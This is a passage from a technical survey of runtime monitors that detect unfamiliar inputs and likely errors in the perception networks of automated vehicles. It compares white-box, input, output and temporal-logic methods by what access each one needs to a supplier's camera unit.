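Suppose the neurons before the output have activations 0.2 and 1.1, and the network assigns 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to "other". The score is 1.3 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.04. If the network assigned 0.5 to each class, the score would be 0.

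A buyer can therefore run the best version of this gradient-based monitor without access to gradients, using only one layer's activations and the full set of class probabilities. On the 1,000-class network, its average AUROC was 0.863. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, it also accepted 55% of the unfamiliar ones.

### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times on the same image, with random neurons switched off each time. A wide spread of answers is the warning sign. If four runs give a pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer is stable, but scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 are a warning. The extra runs take time. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, ten runs in sequence take 200 milliseconds, twice the interval between frames at ten frames a second.

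Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from how much a network's answers vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. The monitor has to interfere with the network while it runs, which requires access to its structure, as *Outside the Box* points out, but it doesn't have to read activations or gradients. If the supplier trained the network with dropout, engineers can leave dropout on during operation. If not, the supplier may have to retrain the network before the spread of its answers is a useful measure of uncertainty.

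A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically of the same design, trained on the same task from different random starting points. Building one requires training data and the right to train, but running it requires only the networks' outputs. A supplier could put five networks in the camera unit and report their disagreement as an extra output. An integrator could also train its own detector and compare it with the bought one, but this would be a black-box comparison of two sources because it doesn't use the internals of the supplier's network.

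### Monitors that learn to predict errors

The methods so far mostly look for unfamiliar images, or for unusual decisions about objects that the network reported. If the network misses a pedestrian, there may be no reported object whose activations the monitor can check. Recent monitors for object detectors examine the activations for the whole frame and learn from examples which activations are associated with missed objects.

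To build such a monitor, engineers run the finished detector on labelled frames and save its activations. They mark each frame as an error if the detector missed an object, and train a small second network to predict these marks from the activations. At run time, the second network receives the live activations and outputs the probability of an error. Engineers do not change the detector's weights or compute its gradients.

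*TRIM*, by Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati at Queen's University Belfast, applies this to CenterPoint, a detector that finds road users in laser scans. A layer of such a network produces many grids of activations, called channels. Each channel shows how strongly one learned pattern occurs across the scene. The monitor reduces each channel to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. Its best version uses 384 channels from two layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. It then passes the numbers for four successive frames to a small network.

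The team tested the monitor on 6,019 frames from NuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 15.25% of frames. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that looked at one frame at a time. Using the detector's highest confidence score to predict errors was worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded and so also contain some very clear detections.

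An AUROC of 0.704 is low for a safety monitor. To catch 95% of the errors, the monitor had to raise a false alarm on 75.9% of the good frames. It would catch about 872 of the 918 error frames but raise about 3,870 false alarms, so roughly 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe their monitor as a supplementary signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

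Layer Feature Attention (*LFA*, Keser and Knoll 2026) is a monitor for camera-based detectors. It averages each channel over the whole image in four of the detector's layers, which gives 3,840 numbers. A small transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each input, combines the four layers and predicts whether the detector missed an object. Keser and Knoll trained the monitor on images held back from the detector's training. A detector usually makes fewer errors on images it was trained on, so a monitor trained on those same images has fewer and less typical errors to learn from.

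They tested it with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on two sets of driving images:

| Images and detector | AUROC | Share of error frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 3.1% |

The AUROC was 0.007 to 0.107 higher than for a baseline that used only the detector's confidence scores. The share of missed errors, in the last column, depends on the alarm threshold, so the row with the lowest AUROC can also have the lowest share of missed errors. In the first row, a simpler monitor that used only the last layer had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.891, but missed just 6% of the error frames at its own threshold. An integrator that chose a monitor by AUROC alone could overlook this low miss rate.

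The third recent monitor, described in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), checks the detector YOLOv8 with the help of DINO, a public general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images. The monitor converts YOLOv8's activations into a vector of 64 numbers and DINO's summary of the same image into another, then computes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor is trained to give a high cosine for images in which YOLOv8 found every person and a low one for images in which it missed someone. It raises an alarm when the cosine is below 0.843. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always close to right angles, so meaningless activations would normally cause an alarm too.

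On everyday photographs from the COCO collection, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.929. Zimmermann and colleagues found that YOLOv8 detected 64.3% of the people in all the images, and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted when its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second figure leaves out the rejected images, on which a vehicle would have to brake or hand over control.

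The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people in all images and 34.2% of those in the accepted images. In bad weather, the most relevant of the six for driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which contradicts its results.

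Part of the monitor's advantage over the methods it was compared with comes from its training labels. Three of those methods learned only from images without missed people, while the new monitor also learned from images with them. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and add a fairer comparison with a monitor that had the same labels and used DINO but none of YOLOv8's activations. In the COCO images that monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people.

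The three monitors would need very different amounts of data from a supplier's camera unit. At four bytes per number and ten frames a second, the summaries that *TRIM* uses amount to about 77 kilobytes a second, and those for Layer Feature Attention to about 154. Either would add little to the unit's output if the unit computed the summaries itself. The YOLOv8 monitor starts from three full sets of channels with about 2.7 million activations per image, or 106 megabytes a second. That is more than the 62 megabytes a second of the raw video, which the integrator would also need to run DINO.

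A monitor's performance also depends on which layers the supplier exports. In *TRIM*, the two earlier layers gave the best results, and adding a third, later layer made them worse. Layer Feature Attention relied most on the second of its four layers for KITTI and on the third for BDD100K. A supplier that exports only the last layer, perhaps because it is the smallest, may leave out the most useful activations.

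### What each missing item rules out

The table shows what each method requires from the component. "Images" means recordings used to build the monitor or set its threshold, and these need not be the supplier's own.

| Method | Images | Weights | Live activations | Gradients | Right to change or retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns | Labelled | Only to select neurons | Yes | Only to select neurons | No |
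| Boxes | Usually labelled | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled | No | Yes | Only for the optional image change | No |
| Gaussian mixture | Labelled if fitted by class | No | Yes | No | No |
| ODIN | For tuning | Only to compute gradients | No | Yes | No, but must rerun the network on an altered image |
| GradNorm, last layer | For the threshold | No | Yes, with all class probabilities | No | No |
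| Monte Carlo dropout | For the threshold | Yes, unless the supplier builds it in | No | No | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | Full training set | No | No | Only during training | Must train several networks |
| Learned error predictor | Labelled, with enough errors | No | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax confidence | For the threshold | No | No | No | No |

An integrator cannot run any of the monitors marked "Yes" in that column without live activations, however much data or documentation it has. Either the supplier can export the activations, or the integrator can use the weights and the raw camera frames to run a second copy of the network on its own computer. The copy has to process each frame exactly as the camera unit does, including any cropping and rounding. Otherwise its activations will differ from the unit's, and the monitor may miss errors that occur only in the unit.

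If the supplier exports activations, the integrator can run most of these methods without the weights. The main exceptions are ODIN's pixel step, which requires gradients with respect to the image, and Monte Carlo dropout, which requires switching off neurons. Exported activations are not enough for these two, but the supplier could still build either one into the unit.

An integrator can sometimes replace missing training data with its own recordings, but this changes what an alarm means. A box monitor built from the integrator's street recordings raises an alarm when an image is unlike those recordings, rather than unlike the images the network learned from. A small set of recordings also produces small boxes and therefore many false alarms.

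For training a learned error predictor, the integrator's recordings may even be better than the supplier's training images, because the detector was not trained on them and they show the roads where the vehicle will drive. However, finding enough errors is difficult. *TRIM* was trained on 3,040 error frames. If the camera unit fails on 1 frame in 1,000, the integrator would have to record and label about 3 million frames, or 84 hours of driving, to collect that many. It could reduce the work by recording in difficult conditions or by using a second sensor to pick out likely errors for people to check.

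Softmax confidence, which some authors class as white-box, is already in the camera unit's list, so the supplier doesn't need to provide anything more for the last row of the table. The integrator may still be unable to compute other scores from the same layer. One example is entropy, H = −Σ p_j ln p_j, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Suppose the network distinguishes ten classes and the unit reports "pedestrian, 0.91". The entropy is 0.30 if the remaining 0.09 belongs to a single other class, and 0.50 if it is spread evenly over all nine. The integrator cannot tell which unless the unit reports all ten probabilities.

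## Monitors that watch the sensor input

An integrator can monitor the images that a network processes without access to the network's weights, activations or gradients. Some monitors raise an alarm when an image is unfamiliar, others when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and others when an image resembles those on which the component has failed before. Most need the raw camera frames, which the camera unit may not pass on. If it does not, the integrator can mount a second camera beside the unit. The second camera's images will also be affected by fog and darkness, but they will not show dirt on the unit's own lens.

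### Reconstruction error

One way to detect unfamiliar images is to train a network to copy familiar ones. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder must learn what its training images have in common, such as grey road below and sky above. As a result, it copies an image well only if the image resembles those it was trained on.

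Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this idea in a monitor called SelfOracle. It watches the camera images of a simulated car that a neural network steers. They built and ran it in six steps:

1. Record images while a person drives in normal conditions. Ten laps on each of three tracks gave 124,638 images.
2. Train the autoencoder to copy these images.
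3. Compute each image's reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the original and the copy, averaged over all pixels and colours.
4. Fit a gamma distribution to the errors. This distribution suits quantities that are always positive and occasionally large, and has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β.
5. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and set the threshold so that a share ε of the fitted distribution lies above it.
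6. While the car drives, average the errors of the last few frames and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

For one set of images, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the mean error, α/β, is about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for a rate of 1%. Engineers can therefore set the threshold without any examples of failures.

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations, with three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions that included darkness, rain, snow and fog. The monitor had to raise an alarm more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for the type of autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting.

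| Chosen ε | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its detailed results give 4.6%. Both rates somewhat understate the number of false alarms, because Stocco and Calzana ignored any that directly followed another, assuming the car would already be responding.

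The fitted threshold did not work well for every version of the monitor. One version, which predicted each frame from earlier ones, had almost the same AUROC as the version in the table (0.915 against 0.924). But at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of the failures, because its threshold was far too high.

SelfOracle could predict some failures six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be partly because the weather in the simulations worsened gradually, which gave early signs of trouble. Researchers have since used SelfOracle mainly as a baseline, including in comparisons with white-box monitors.

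The delivery vehicle's monitor could also miss an unusual pedestrian if it relies on reconstruction error averaged over the whole image. A pedestrian who fills 40 by 100 pixels covers about 0.2% of a 1920 by 1080 image, so the average hardly changes even if the autoencoder fails to copy the pedestrian at all. A leafy street may raise the average more because leaves are hard to copy.

### Foundation-model embeddings

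Newer monitors compare the content of images instead of their pixels. They use a vision foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a very large and varied collection of images. Several such models are public, including DINO, which Zimmermann and colleagues used in their white-box monitor, and CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. The model turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Images with similar content have similar embeddings.

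*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the embeddings of four vision foundation models reveal unfamiliar driving images. Keser and Orhan worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, and one stated motivation was that networks in vehicles may be proprietary or inaccessible. The team computed embeddings for the training images of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, and fitted a distribution to those embeddings. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its embedding has a low density under this distribution.

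They compared several ways to fit the distribution, including the Gaussian mixtures that white-box monitors fit to activations. The best results came from a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible function g that maps the embeddings to points with a standard normal distribution. The density of an embedding f is then

p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J(f)|,

where N is the standard normal density and J(f) is the matrix of g's derivatives at f. The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or shrinks the space around f.

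The best monitor used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. The last column shows how many unfamiliar images the monitor accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 0.95 | 16% |
| Objects inserted by computer | 0.99 | 2% |
| Dense artificial fog | 1.00 | 0% |
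| Artificial rain on the lens | 1.00 | 2% |

It did less well on subtler changes, accepting 36% of images with thin artificial fog and 35% of images taken in real rain with no drops on the lens.

Keser and colleagues also applied several established monitors to a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. ODIN had an AUROC below 0.6 on all four sets in the table. GradNorm reached 0.98 in fog and 0.99 in rain, but only 0.80 for real obstacles and 0.45 for inserted objects. The monitor without access to the network therefore recognised unfamiliar images at least as well as the monitors with access. Part of the advantage of the monitor without access came from a more powerful encoder. When it used a CLIP encoder of the same design as the segmentation network's, its AUROC in fog and rain was between 0.85 and 0.95, which is lower than GradNorm's.

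The team separately tested whether the monitor also finds images on which a perception network performs badly. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from India. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either covers, for each class, and then averages over the classes. One network scored 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor ranked as most familiar. A vehicle that discarded the other three quarters would thus gain less than 6 percentage points.

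### Training data the integrator does not have

SelfOracle and the Cityscapes monitor both use the training data of the driving or perception network to learn which inputs are familiar. Stocco and Calzana call SelfOracle black-box because it does not read the steering network's internals, but it is a data-box method because it needs that network's training data. The integrator of the camera unit would have to use its own recordings instead, and the monitor could then both raise false alarms and miss inputs that are unfamiliar to the network.

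Suppose a simple monitor checks only an image's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. The supplier trained the network on images with a brightness from 20 to 180. The integrator recorded its delivery rounds on summer days, when brightness ranged from 90 to 230, and its monitor accepts any image in that range.

| Scene | Brightness | Familiar to the network | Familiar to the monitor | Outcome |
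|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street at noon | 130 | Yes | Yes | No alarm, as intended |
| Lit street at night | 40 | Yes | No | Needless alarm |
| Low sun on a wet road | 210 | No | Yes | No alarm, though the network never saw such a scene |
| Snow in full sun | 245 | No | No | Alarm, as intended |

Real monitors compare hundreds of features, and the integrator's recordings can differ from the supplier's training images in any of them. Adding more recordings does not solve the problem. Night scenes would stop the needless alarms at night, but the monitor treats every kind of scene the integrator adds as familiar, even if the supplier never trained the model on it.

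The integrator also cannot measure how often its monitor misses an unfamiliar scene. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a component's intended scope. Engineers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on familiar images and rank monitors on particular test sets, but even with the supplier's data they cannot tell what share of out-of-scope cases a monitor will detect in use.

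If the supplier cooperates, the integrator can use a public foundation model to work around the missing training data. The supplier could use the model to compute embeddings for its training images and hand over only the distribution fitted to them. For embeddings of 768 numbers, a single Gaussian consists of 768 means and 295,296 variances and covariances, or about 1.2 megabytes at four bytes each. The integrator could then run the monitor on its camera frames without receiving any training images, and the camera unit would not have to export activations.

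### Whether unfamiliar means wrong

Even with the supplier's data, a monitor that detects unfamiliar images may not detect errors well. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly its model scope. Ferreira and colleagues later also argued for judging monitors this way.

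They also argue that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. In one example, they brightened small photographs before giving them to a network that distinguishes ten kinds of object:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

If a tester counts the photographs at factor 2 as unfamiliar, a monitor earns credit for rejecting all of them, even though the network gets four in five right.

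Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would be an imperfect detector of errors. Based on the accuracy figures, the network would make 63 errors on 1,000 original photographs and 448 on 1,000 photographs brightened at factor 3. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph and no originals would raise 1,000 alarms, of which 448 would coincide with errors, and would miss the 63 errors on the originals. Its AUROC for unfamiliar images would be 1, but its precision for errors would be 45% and its recall 88%. At factor 2, precision would fall to about 20% and recall to 76%.

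Guérin and colleagues ran such tests on a larger scale, comparing six monitors across 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. The monitors included the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor from *Outside the Box*. Some images showed new kinds of object, some had been blurred or otherwise changed, and some contained small alterations meant to fool the network. They conclude that excellent results on unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and do not show which monitor best detects the network's errors. Their networks classified small photographs, so the size of the effect for driving is uncertain.

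The tests on Indian street scenes show a similar mismatch in driving images. Keser and colleagues set their best monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and it rejected almost every Indian image. Their three segmentation networks still classified 52% to 65% of the pixels in the Indian images correctly, averaged over the classes. The monitor correctly detected that these images were unfamiliar, but its alarms could not separate the images the networks handled well from those they handled badly.

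Several later papers adopt the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) evaluates monitors by the errors they reject and notes that a network usually misclassifies some of its training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* treats unfamiliarity as, at best, a rough proxy for errors.

There are still reasons to monitor unfamiliarity. Engineers test a component under certain conditions, and their results are weak evidence of how it performs under others. A network that interprets one unfamiliar scene correctly may fail on the next, and nobody knows how often. A safety assessor may therefore want an alarm for any unfamiliar scene, even one the network interprets correctly. Monitors for unfamiliar images also don't need examples of errors, which are scarce for a good component. Guérin and colleagues' argument does not rule out such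 monitors. They describe familiarity and model scope as two ways to evaluate a monitor, and the same monitor can be tested against either.

"Wrong" also needs a definition for tasks more complicated than classification. An image has no single correct steering angle, so Stocco and Calzana counted crashes and departures from the road. For a detector, engineers must decide how far a reported object may be from the real one, and *TRIM* found that its monitor's AUROC depended on the distance allowed.

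*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead treats an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. An image can look ordinary and produce a confident output even when those features are missing. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the input, the output and this internal representation as things to monitor, but an integrator without access to the internals can monitor only the first two.

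Guérin and colleagues also suggest removing misclassified images before fitting a monitor, which they found improves its performance. An integrator who lacks the original training data could use its own labelled recordings to test the camera unit, then fit the monitor only to frames that the unit handled correctly. If the unit missed pedestrians in low sun, those frames are left out, and the monitor becomes more likely to raise an alarm in similar scenes. The monitor would still raise needless alarms at night until the integrator added night recordings.

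### Leaving the operational design domain

Some limits of the operational design domain are easy to check without looking at an image. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* gives the example of a component designed for Germany. Suppose that half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle is abroad, and that a location check detects 99% of these. The check then detects at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. These figures are invented, but engineers can estimate real ones from data and expert judgement, which they cannot do for a general detector of unfamiliar images.

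Such rules cover only the conditions that engineers thought of. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) instead presents a method for learning the boundary of the operational design domain from how the complete system behaves. This domain is defined as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. The monitor reads a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave the domain. The learning method treats the component as a black box and searches for the monitor's mistakes to improve it.

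For the delivery vehicle, an integrator could apply the method like this:

1. Simulate many drives with different daylight, rain, speeds and traffic, using the camera unit's network to detect pedestrians.
2. For each drive, record what the real vehicle could observe, such as the time, the rain sensor's reading and its own speed. Also record whether it came too close to a pedestrian.
3. Train a small model to predict danger from the observations. It might learn to raise an alarm when it is raining and the sun is low.
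4. Simulate further drives and look for disagreements, in which danger came without an alarm or an alarm without danger. This check is called conformance testing, and each disagreement is a counterexample.
5. Add the counterexamples to the training data, train the model again and repeat the search.

If the search rarely finds a new counterexample after several rounds, the integrator can test the finished monitor on fresh, randomly chosen simulated drives. If none of 3,000 drives contains a danger without an alarm, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.1% of all such simulated drives would contain one. This figure holds only for drives like the simulated ones. If the simulator's rain is easier to see through than real rain, the monitor will raise its alarm too late on the road.

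A monitor would need only a clock and a report of cloud cover to recognise the dim mornings and clear afternoons on which Boeing's TaxiNet steered badly. Such a monitor would miss failures that depend on something it cannot observe, such as a pedestrian whose dark coat blends into a hedge on a clear day.

The method does not require the component's internals or training data, but the integrator has to run the component in the simulator. A supplier could provide compiled code for this. Otherwise the integrator may have to place the camera unit in front of a screen, whose limited brightness and resolution then affect the results.

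### Learning from recorded errors

An integrator that can run the component on labelled images can record where it fails and train a monitor to predict those failures from the image alone. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) created the failures by degrading good images. They demonstrated the method on a network that reads seven kinds of German speed-limit sign with 98% accuracy on clear images.

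They first identified haze and blur as likely causes of errors. To add haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

The haze strength ε ranges from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.4 and a haze value of 200, pixel values of 50 and 100 become 110 and 140. The difference between them shrinks from 50 to 30, so the sign is harder to read. The blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

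Five strengths of haze and five of blur give 25 combinations. Vardal and colleagues applied each combination to 4,110 images, which made 102,750 images in total, and measured the sign reader's accuracy separately for each combination. They sorted the combinations into three groups:

| Accuracy of the sign reader | Combinations | Response of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 15 | Drive normally |
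| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit the speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Hand over control or stop |

They then trained a second network to assign each image to a group, and it was right for 92% of the test images. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right for 60%, because 15 of the 25 combinations belong to that group.

Each label applies to a whole combination of haze and blur, so if the sign reader gets 35% of the images in one combination right, the monitor still learns to treat all of them as dangerous. A perfect score would therefore mean only that the monitor recognised the amount of haze and blur, and it could still accept a clear image that the sign reader misread. The 92% may also be too high, because the team split the degraded images at random and the training and test sets probably contained different versions of the same photographs. The team tested the monitor only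 on the kind of artificial haze and blur it was trained on, and say that it needs validation on more realistic examples.

The method suits an integrator because it needs only labelled images and the component's outputs on degraded versions of them. It also lets the integrator choose what counts as dangerous.

Other monitors predict individual errors, whereas *TRIM* warns about the whole frame. In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a detector on labelled street images, collected the images with missed objects and trained a second network to mark the objects that detector missed. The second network receives only the camera image and outputs the likely centre, size and class of each missed object.

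On KITTI images, the monitor found 88.1% of the missed objects with a precision of 82.0%. For every 100 objects the detector missed, it would find 88 and report about 19 false ones. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary driving, because Yang and colleagues built their data set from images in which the detector had missed something. A good detector misses nothing in most frames, and any alarm on those frames would be false.

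Yang and colleagues let a network learn the pattern of errors because hand-written rules based on the usual explanations, such as an object being small or partly hidden, would overlook some of them. More than 28% of the objects that two detectors missed matched none of these explanations. The two detectors also tended to miss different objects in the same image, so a monitor trained for one detector may not work for another. An integrator would have to check the monitor, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the supplier updated the camera unit.

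Both methods work without the component's training data, because the integrator learns about the component's failures from its own images, but it has to label them. Adding artificial haze produces errors quickly, but only errors due to haze. The integrator can cover every cause by using natural errors instead, though these are as slow to collect as those for training a white-box error predictor.

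## Monitors that check outputs and compare independent sources

Error predictors that watch the camera image need raw frames and many labelled mistakes, and the integrator of the camera unit may have neither. The integrator always has the object list, though, and can check it against simple rules, measure how reliable the confidence scores are, and compare it with a second source such as a laser scanner. If the unit accepts images from outside, the integrator can also test whether the unit's answers are stable.

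### Consistency rules

Suppose the unit reports a pedestrian 18 metres ahead and, a tenth of a second later, 15 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 1.4 of those 3 metres. The pedestrian would have had to run at 58 km/h to cover the other 1.6 metres, so at least one of the distances is wrong or the two reports concern different people.

A rule like this needs some tolerance, because two distance errors of 0.8 metres in opposite directions are enough to produce the jump, and they may be harmless. If the integrator compares distances five frames apart instead, the same 1.6 metres corresponds to only 12 km/h, which a running person can reach. The rule then raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real error.

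Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, define a model assertion as a short program that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, with zero meaning that nothing looks wrong. They wrote several assertions for models that detect vehicles in street video and driving data, none longer than 60 lines of code. To measure precision, they drew 50 alarms at random for each assertion and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

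| What sets off the alarm | Alarms with a real model error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle vanishes and soon reappears | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| A laser-scanner box has no matching camera box | 98% |

Some of the errors in the street video had higher confidence scores than 94% of the detector's boxes. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

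Precision would probably be lower for a good product, because the detectors Kang and colleagues used made many mistakes for the rules to find. On a standard accuracy scale that runs to 100, the street-video detector scored 34.4 and the camera detector for the driving data scored 10.6. If a camera unit fails on 1 frame in 1,000, false alarms will make up a larger share of all alarms. The test also did not measure recall, because the team checked only cases that had set off an alarm.

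Kang and colleagues also used the rules to correct labels automatically, for instance by filling in a vehicle that vanished for one frame. Training on these corrections raised the street-video detector's score from 34.4 to 49.9. An integrator cannot retrain the camera unit, but it could send the flagged recordings to the supplier.

### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers who write many rules need a precise notation, and some use temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. Older temporal logics work on a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle. An object list is harder to describe because its length changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues developed in 2018, solves this by allowing statements about "every object" or "some object" in a frame. A rule can also compare an object's class or confidence in one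 frame with its values in another.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that evaluates such rules while the system runs. The tool also supports an extension of TQTL that can compare the positions and overlap of boxes. One rule in the paper requires any object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, to have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.

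For the delivery vehicle, it is more useful to turn the rule round, so that the alarm comes as soon as a pedestrian vanishes. In words:

*If the unit reported a pedestrian in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.8, and the box was not near an edge of the image, then the unit must report the same pedestrian in the current frame with a confidence above 0.5.*

In a simplified logical notation, with O(t) for the objects in frame t:

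□ ∀p ∈ O(t−1): [pedestrian(p) ∧ conf(p) > 0.8 ∧ inside(p)] → ∃q ∈ O(t): [same(p, q) ∧ conf(q) > 0.5]

The symbol □ means "in every frame", ∀ "for every", ∧ "and", → "implies" and ∃ "there is". The unit's list has no identity numbers, so the integrator has to decide when p and q count as the same person, for example when their boxes overlap by at least 30%.

Here is the rule applied to five frames in which a pedestrian, A, stands in the middle of the image:

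| Frame | Reported | What the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0.91 | Nothing, as there is no earlier frame | Holds |
| 2 | A, 0.88 | A, who had 0.91 in frame 1 | Holds |
| 3 | No one | A, who had 0.88 in frame 2 | Alarm |
| 4 | A, 0.90 | Nothing, as frame 3 was empty | Holds |
| 5 | A, 0.72 | A, who had 0.90 in frame 4 | Holds |

The original PerceMon rule would raise its alarm in frame 4, when A appears with high confidence after being absent from frame 3. This is one frame later, but the rule would also raise an alarm for a pedestrian whom the detector found too late. It would do the same for someone who had just stepped out from behind a van.

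If A stayed missing after frame 3, the new rule would raise only one alarm, because from frame 4 onwards A would be missing from the previous frame's list too. The integrator would have to keep that alarm active for a while. If a second pedestrian, B, stood in the road throughout and never appeared on the list, the rule would raise no alarm for B in any of the five frames.

Matching boxes by overlap works only if the frame rate is high enough. A pedestrian half a metre wide crossing the road at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres between frames at ten frames a second, so the pedestrian's boxes in consecutive frames overlap by about 70%. At two frames a second, the pedestrian moves 75 centimetres and the boxes do not overlap. Kang and colleagues left out their flicker rule for the driving data because those recordings had only two labelled frames a second.

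Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in a driving simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. Checking the confidence rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 0.5 milliseconds with ten, which is fast enough for a vehicle. The time grows exponentially with the number of different objects a rule mentions, so complicated rules could be slow to check. The researchers did not measure what share of detection errors the rules caught.

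Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extend TQTL with more geometry and apply it to recorded data. In six KITTI frames spanning 0.2 seconds, a detector labels a person first as a cyclist and then as a pedestrian, which breaks a rule that an object must keep its class. To keep the formulas short, they assume that the detector always detects objects and that a tracker gives each object a number that stays the same across frames. They assigned these numbers by hand for this example. They note that engineers can drop these assumptions by writing longer formulas.

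They also suggest that carmakers and suppliers use such formulas to state requirements. A carmaker might want the detector to recognise every object within range of the laser scanner, while the supplier might promise this only for objects above a certain size in pixels. Once the two companies have written down a rule, either can check recorded outputs against it without access to the network.

A rule can return a margin as well as a yes or no. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses a version of temporal logic that gives each condition a robustness value, which is negative when the condition fails. When several conditions must all hold, the rule's robustness is the smallest of their values. Suppose the model's confidence in a pedestrian detection must stay at or above 0.5 for three frames, and it is 0.91, 0.88 and 0.55.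 The margins are 0.41, 0.38 and 0.05, so the rule holds with a robustness of 0.05. The integrator could treat such a narrow margin as an early warning.

Some conditions, such as whether a robot has folded a cloth properly, are hard to express in terms of listed objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines conditions by how close the current observation's embedding is to that of a reference observation. A rule can then require the robot to reach one reference scene before another. In tests on robot manipulation, the results agreed closely with the true state of the task. These rules need the sensor data, so an integrator that receives only an object list cannot use them.

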